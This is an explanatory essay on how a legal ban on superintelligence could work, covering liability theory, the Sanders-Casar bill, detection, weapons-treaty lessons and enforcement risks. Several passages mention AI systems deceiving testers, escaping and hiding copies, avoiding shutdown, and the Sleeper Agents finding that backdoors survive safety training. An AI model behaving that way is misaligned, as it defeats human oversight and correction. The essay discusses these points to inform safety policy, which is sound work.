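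Anyone who can switch off chips remotely has great power over everyone who depends on them. A government could use that power against a foreign rival or a domestic critic. It could also exempt its own AI projects, which liability hardly affects either. Hackers might steal the power too. Ansari describes a proposal in which several governments would have to approve each operating licence, so that none could decide alone. Nobody has yet worked out who would choose those governments, or what would happen to a training run if one of them did not answer.

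## What would a strict prohibition have to do?

Compute controls restrict the chips a developer needs. A prohibition would forbid the superintelligent system itself, however someone built it.

### Paying, asking first and forbidding

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the theory behind this choice in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a liability rule, one person may take or damage what belongs to another without asking, as long as they pay a price set by a court. Under a property rule, they need the owner's consent first and must pay whatever the owner asks. An inalienability rule forbids a transfer, such as the sale of a kidney, even when both sides want it.

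Liability rules are useful when bargaining would fail. If a town wants to build a park on land that belongs to a thousand people, a single owner can hold out for an enormous price, so the law lets the town take the land and pay its market value. Bargaining also fails for drivers, who can't negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit.

A liability rule would spare a developer of superintelligence from negotiating with 8 billion people, but it protects them only if the developer can pay damages and a court can order it to. Otherwise the developer imposes the risk without paying for it. The law can then require consent through a collective decision, such as a vote in a legislature, or forbid the project.

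Calabresi and Melamed's argument for forbidding some sales applies here. If a landowner sells to a polluting factory, both gain but the neighbours lose, and there may be too many neighbours to negotiate with or compensate. If the pollution clearly does more harm than the factory does good, forbidding the sale may be the most efficient solution. A developer and its investors resemble the factory and the landowner, and everyone else resembles the neighbours.

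"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" explains why the law punishes thieves instead of just making them pay for what they took. If payment were enough, anyone could take property against the owner's wishes and pay for it afterward, which would turn a property rule into a liability rule. A ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness if a developer could afford the fine, because the developer could treat the fine as the price of building it.

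### How high must the risk be?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a superintelligent system would add $100 trillion a year to the world's income, roughly doubling it. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, those gains are worth about $3.3 quadrillion today. With extinction valued at $80 quadrillion, as before, a permanent ban is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is above about 4.2 per cent and nobody can ever reduce it.

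Experts in the survey Friedman cites gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for AI as a whole, which is too close to this threshold to settle the matter. The threshold is also sensitive to assumptions. It would fall to 2.1 per cent if weaker AI systems that stayed legal could provide half the gains. It would be far lower for someone who counts the loss of future generations.

The case for a ban is weaker if the developer can build the same system more safely. If precautions could reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent, the expected harm would be $80 trillion, less than one year's gains. The law should then require the precautions and let the developer go ahead, as a licence would. A ban makes sense while nobody knows how to make the system safe enough.

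A temporary ban is easier to justify than a permanent one. In this example, a year's delay costs $100 trillion, so it is worthwhile if safety research done in that year lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.125 percentage points. Without progress on safety, the delay would do little more than postpone the danger.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September, would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing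 the federal government.

The ban would also cover weaker systems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

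The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. A president who disliked the department might try to leave its posts empty, but that would prolong the pause.

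A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, applies both penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the prohibitions. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that the 20-year maximum would apply only in some cases, and Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

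Neither penalty requires harm to have occurred. Including recklessness matters because a model may develop abilities during training that its designers did not intend. An executive who knew this might happen and ignored the risk could be guilty even if she hoped it wouldn't.

But the bill seems to set the same maximum penalties for very different offences, so a company that has already committed a lesser offence has little reason to avoid a worse one. It could face dissolution for one oversized training run as well as for building a superintelligence.

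### A line that officials can test in advance

If a finished superintelligence might escape or deceive its testers, a ban has to stop a project before the system exists. The bill has four ways of defining what is banned.

| A system is forbidden or paused if it | Can officials check before training? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds human cognition in most domains | No | The system already exists when testers find out |
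| Could destroy or disempower humanity | No | Nobody can safely run the full test |
| Has a precursor characteristic | Partly, by testing earlier models | Existing models may already have some |
| Took 10^25 or more operations to train | Yes, from the planned chips and training time | It measures size, not danger |

The first definition also narrowed within three weeks. The summary of 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version introduced on 23 September covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains. Neither summary specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best expert in each field. A model might reach the average person's level years before it reaches the best experts' level.

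The word "superintelligence" has also become less clear. Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A federal ban on superintelligence could then use the same term that other federal documents use for ordinary chatbots.

The list of precursors solves part of the timing problem, because officials can test today's models for signs of what the next ones might do. But the list may already cover models in use. The bill's sponsors claim in their press release that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw what leading developers make today, which would be a much broader ban than its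 title suggests.

A narrower law could forbid automation of AI research above a measured limit. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. Lawmakers could base the limit on such an estimate. But the estimate is uncertain, and a developer reporting its own figures would have a reason to understate them.

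Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He thinks some Republicans might support it. The broader bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. Like other bills that haven't passed, the broader bill will expire in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

The threshold of 10^25 operations is the only line in the table that an engineer could check with simple arithmetic before training. A hundred thousand H100 chips would cross it in about three days, but a site with 1,000, small enough to hide, would cross it in less than ten months.

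### Finding an attempt in time

Even dissolving a company takes only what it has, and prison may not deter a founder who stands to gain billions. A ban, like a licensing system, therefore needs a high chance of detecting violations in time to stop them. Counting AI chips is only one way to do this.

Employees could also reveal a secret project. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. With 500 employees, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 99.3 per cent. With 50 employees it is 39 per cent, and with 20 it is 18 per cent. The real chances would be lower if the company chose its most loyal people. Automated AI research would make secret projects harder to discover because they would need fewer employees, which gives governments a practical reason to limit such automation early.

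The bill's ban on funding could help with start-ups that have too little to lose, because a government may find it easier to deter their rich investors. Suppose an investment fund has $100 billion and would own 2 per cent of a start-up seeking a $5 trillion prize. The fund could gain $100 billion, so by the detection condition used for licences, a 50 per cent chance of detection would deter it if the penalty took everything it had.

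### Stopping it

The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to avoid shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The department may use both powers too late. Officials would have to find every copy of a model to destroy it, and an escaped system could hide some.

A developer may also struggle to remove a capability when ordered to. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when they saw a particular cue. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and some of it taught the models to hide the behaviour better. A developer's assurance to a department that it had removed a danger might therefore be wrong.

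The most useful power would be to halt a training run, disconnect the chips and hold every copy of the unfinished model until a court had heard the case. The bill also forbids possession, so it could apply to someone who had trained nothing but had stolen a forbidden model or bought it abroad.

### Two proposals beyond American law

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted the statement in the data centre moratorium bill. The statement's supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey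 Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, public buy-in is a form of collective consent, so the statement's proposed ban is closer to a property rule. It includes a way to lift the ban, whereas the ban in the Sanders and Casar bill would be permanent unless Congress repealed it. The statement's conditions make sense if safety is solvable. But it doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or how to measure public support, and it has no means of enforcement.

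The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has the most detailed proposal. Its draft international agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and monitor runs above 10^22. Inspectors would watch every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster just below that size would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the cluster limit helps enforce the training limit, at least for now.

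Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute cap, so MIRI's draft would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This would close a gap in the bill's compute threshold, but it would restrict what scientists may study and publish. In 1979 the US government won a temporary court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A short description of a better training method could spread even faster.

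MIRI thinks its agreement could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but accepts that technical progress might undermine it and that the political will is missing. The bill would at least make international agreements a goal of American policy and have the new department pursue them with the State Department, with export controls as additional pressure.

A similar proposal from campaigners in Britain, ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, would forbid superintelligence in the UK, restrict its precursors and have the government lead treaty negotiations. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

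### What weapons treaties teach

Sanders compares a superintelligence treaty to the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated almost 2,700 missiles, with inspectors from each side visiting the other's bases. Those inspectors counted weapons that both countries had already built and declared, whereas a superintelligence treaty would have to stop a project that a country might never disclose.

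Iraq shows why inspectors must be able to look beyond declared sites. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections, yet after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at a site they were already visiting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter. Governments responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. An AI treaty that let inspectors check only registered data centres would have the same weakness as the earlier inspections.

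The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. A ban that nobody can check mainly restrains the countries that meant to obey it, and may leave them less prepared for those that didn't.

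Like a biological laboratory, a data centre can be used for both lawful and forbidden work. But a large AI training run needs chips that only a few factories can make, much as a nuclear programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium. If training ever needs so little hardware that inspectors can't track it, a treaty will have the same weakness as the biological weapons ban.

### Rivals abroad

Some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries agree to one, according to Casar. If a foreign developer is close behind and less careful, an American ban could increase the risk. If it is several years behind, the ban could give governments time to negotiate a treaty, but this would help only if they used that time. Congress could also pass a ban that took effect once China adopted a similar one and both countries allowed inspections. Representative Ro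 Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

Trump rejects limits of this kind. In his United Nations speech on 22 September, he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, said that whoever won superintelligence would win overall, and promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". His administration prefers voluntary measures. In June he signed an order that lets developers voluntarily share their models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. If he vetoed a ban, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

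Trump and Sanders disagree about what would happen to the first country to build superintelligence, and the answer affects how hard a treaty would be to keep. If that country would control the system and dominate the others, each country has a reason to cheat even when it trusts its rivals to comply, so the treaty needs penalties that outweigh the gains from building it first. If the system would probably kill its makers too, no country gains by building it, and the treaty mainly needs inspections to reassure each country that the others have not started by mistake or out of fear.

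Penalties are the weakest part of any treaty. A coalition can cut off chips and trade, but some countries could survive that. The last resort is force, and an attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that killed millions. Agreement between the United States and China therefore matters more than the number of smaller countries that sign.

### Is the risk too speculative?

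Critics can fairly object that nobody has built a superintelligence or measured how dangerous it would be. Extinction is priced so high that even a tiny chance of it has a large expected cost, so a careless version of the argument could be used to justify banning almost anything.

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that its particle collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and other bodies with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them. AI developers have no similar record. That doesn't show that the risk from AI is high, but it makes the risk harder to rule out.

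Some insiders think the risk is high. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who researches safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Both support the bill. Their support is more persuasive because they know the technology well and the law could destroy their employers' plans. But employees who volunteer to endorse a bill are not a representative sample of those who build AI.

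*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes past promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if they could not keep their systems safe. A legal ban would hold every competitor to such a promise at once, so no company would fall behind by keeping it.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Someone can accept that the risk is real and still prefer licences to a ban, provided the developer bears the burden of proof.

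### Lost medicines and growth

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls a ban "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

The medical argument against delay is stronger than the economic one. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million preventable deaths, or 0.375 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. That threshold is three times the one in the earlier calculation, which counted only income.

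Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and says he is excited about medical breakthroughs. A specialised model that predicts how a drug binds to a protein doesn't need to outperform people at most tasks. The strength of this reply depends on what the law prohibits. Its list of banned precursors could include a general research assistant that was also good at designing AI systems, or a biology model whose knowledge could help someone make a weapon. A narrower ban would preserve more of the benefits but leave more routes to superintelligence open.

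### Vague crimes

A criminal law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges could not agree which crimes qualified. A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence might face the same challenge, especially with 20 years in prison at stake.

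The bill's sponsors compare its prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Chemists can measure how enriched uranium is, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence that is as clear. The bill's list of six characteristics makes it more specific, though people could still disagree about what a phrase such as "greatly accelerate" means.

Congress could reserve prison for breaking a precise rule, such as exceeding a compute limit or ignoring an order to stop. The department could use the broader definition to decide when to issue such an order, and a developer could ask for a ruling before starting work. An engineer would know beforehand what could send her to prison. But someone could build a dangerous system within the limits and would commit no crime unless they ignored an order to stop.

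### Power in the hands of the enforcer

A department that can inspect every large AI project and seize forbidden models would itself be very powerful. It might harass a company that criticised the president, or keep a seized model for government use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) for giving superintelligence to individuals instead of directing it centrally. But distributing a system widely doesn't help if nobody can control it, and a private company that built one first might be more powerful than the department.

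The bill might also leave the government exempt. It applies to any "person or entity", and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019) that "person" in a federal law normally doesn't include the federal government. A court might read "entity" more broadly, but a ban would be safer if it named the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Otherwise the government could become the only lawful developer, and rival countries would have good reason to doubt that the United States had stopped.

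An agency enforcing a ban must be able to halt work and destroy models, but it does not need to be able to run them. Congress could forbid the agency to use anything it seized, require a judge's approval soon after any emergency order, and let foreign inspectors check government sites as well as private ones. Any military would find the last condition the hardest to accept, because the inspectors would see computers that also do secret work.
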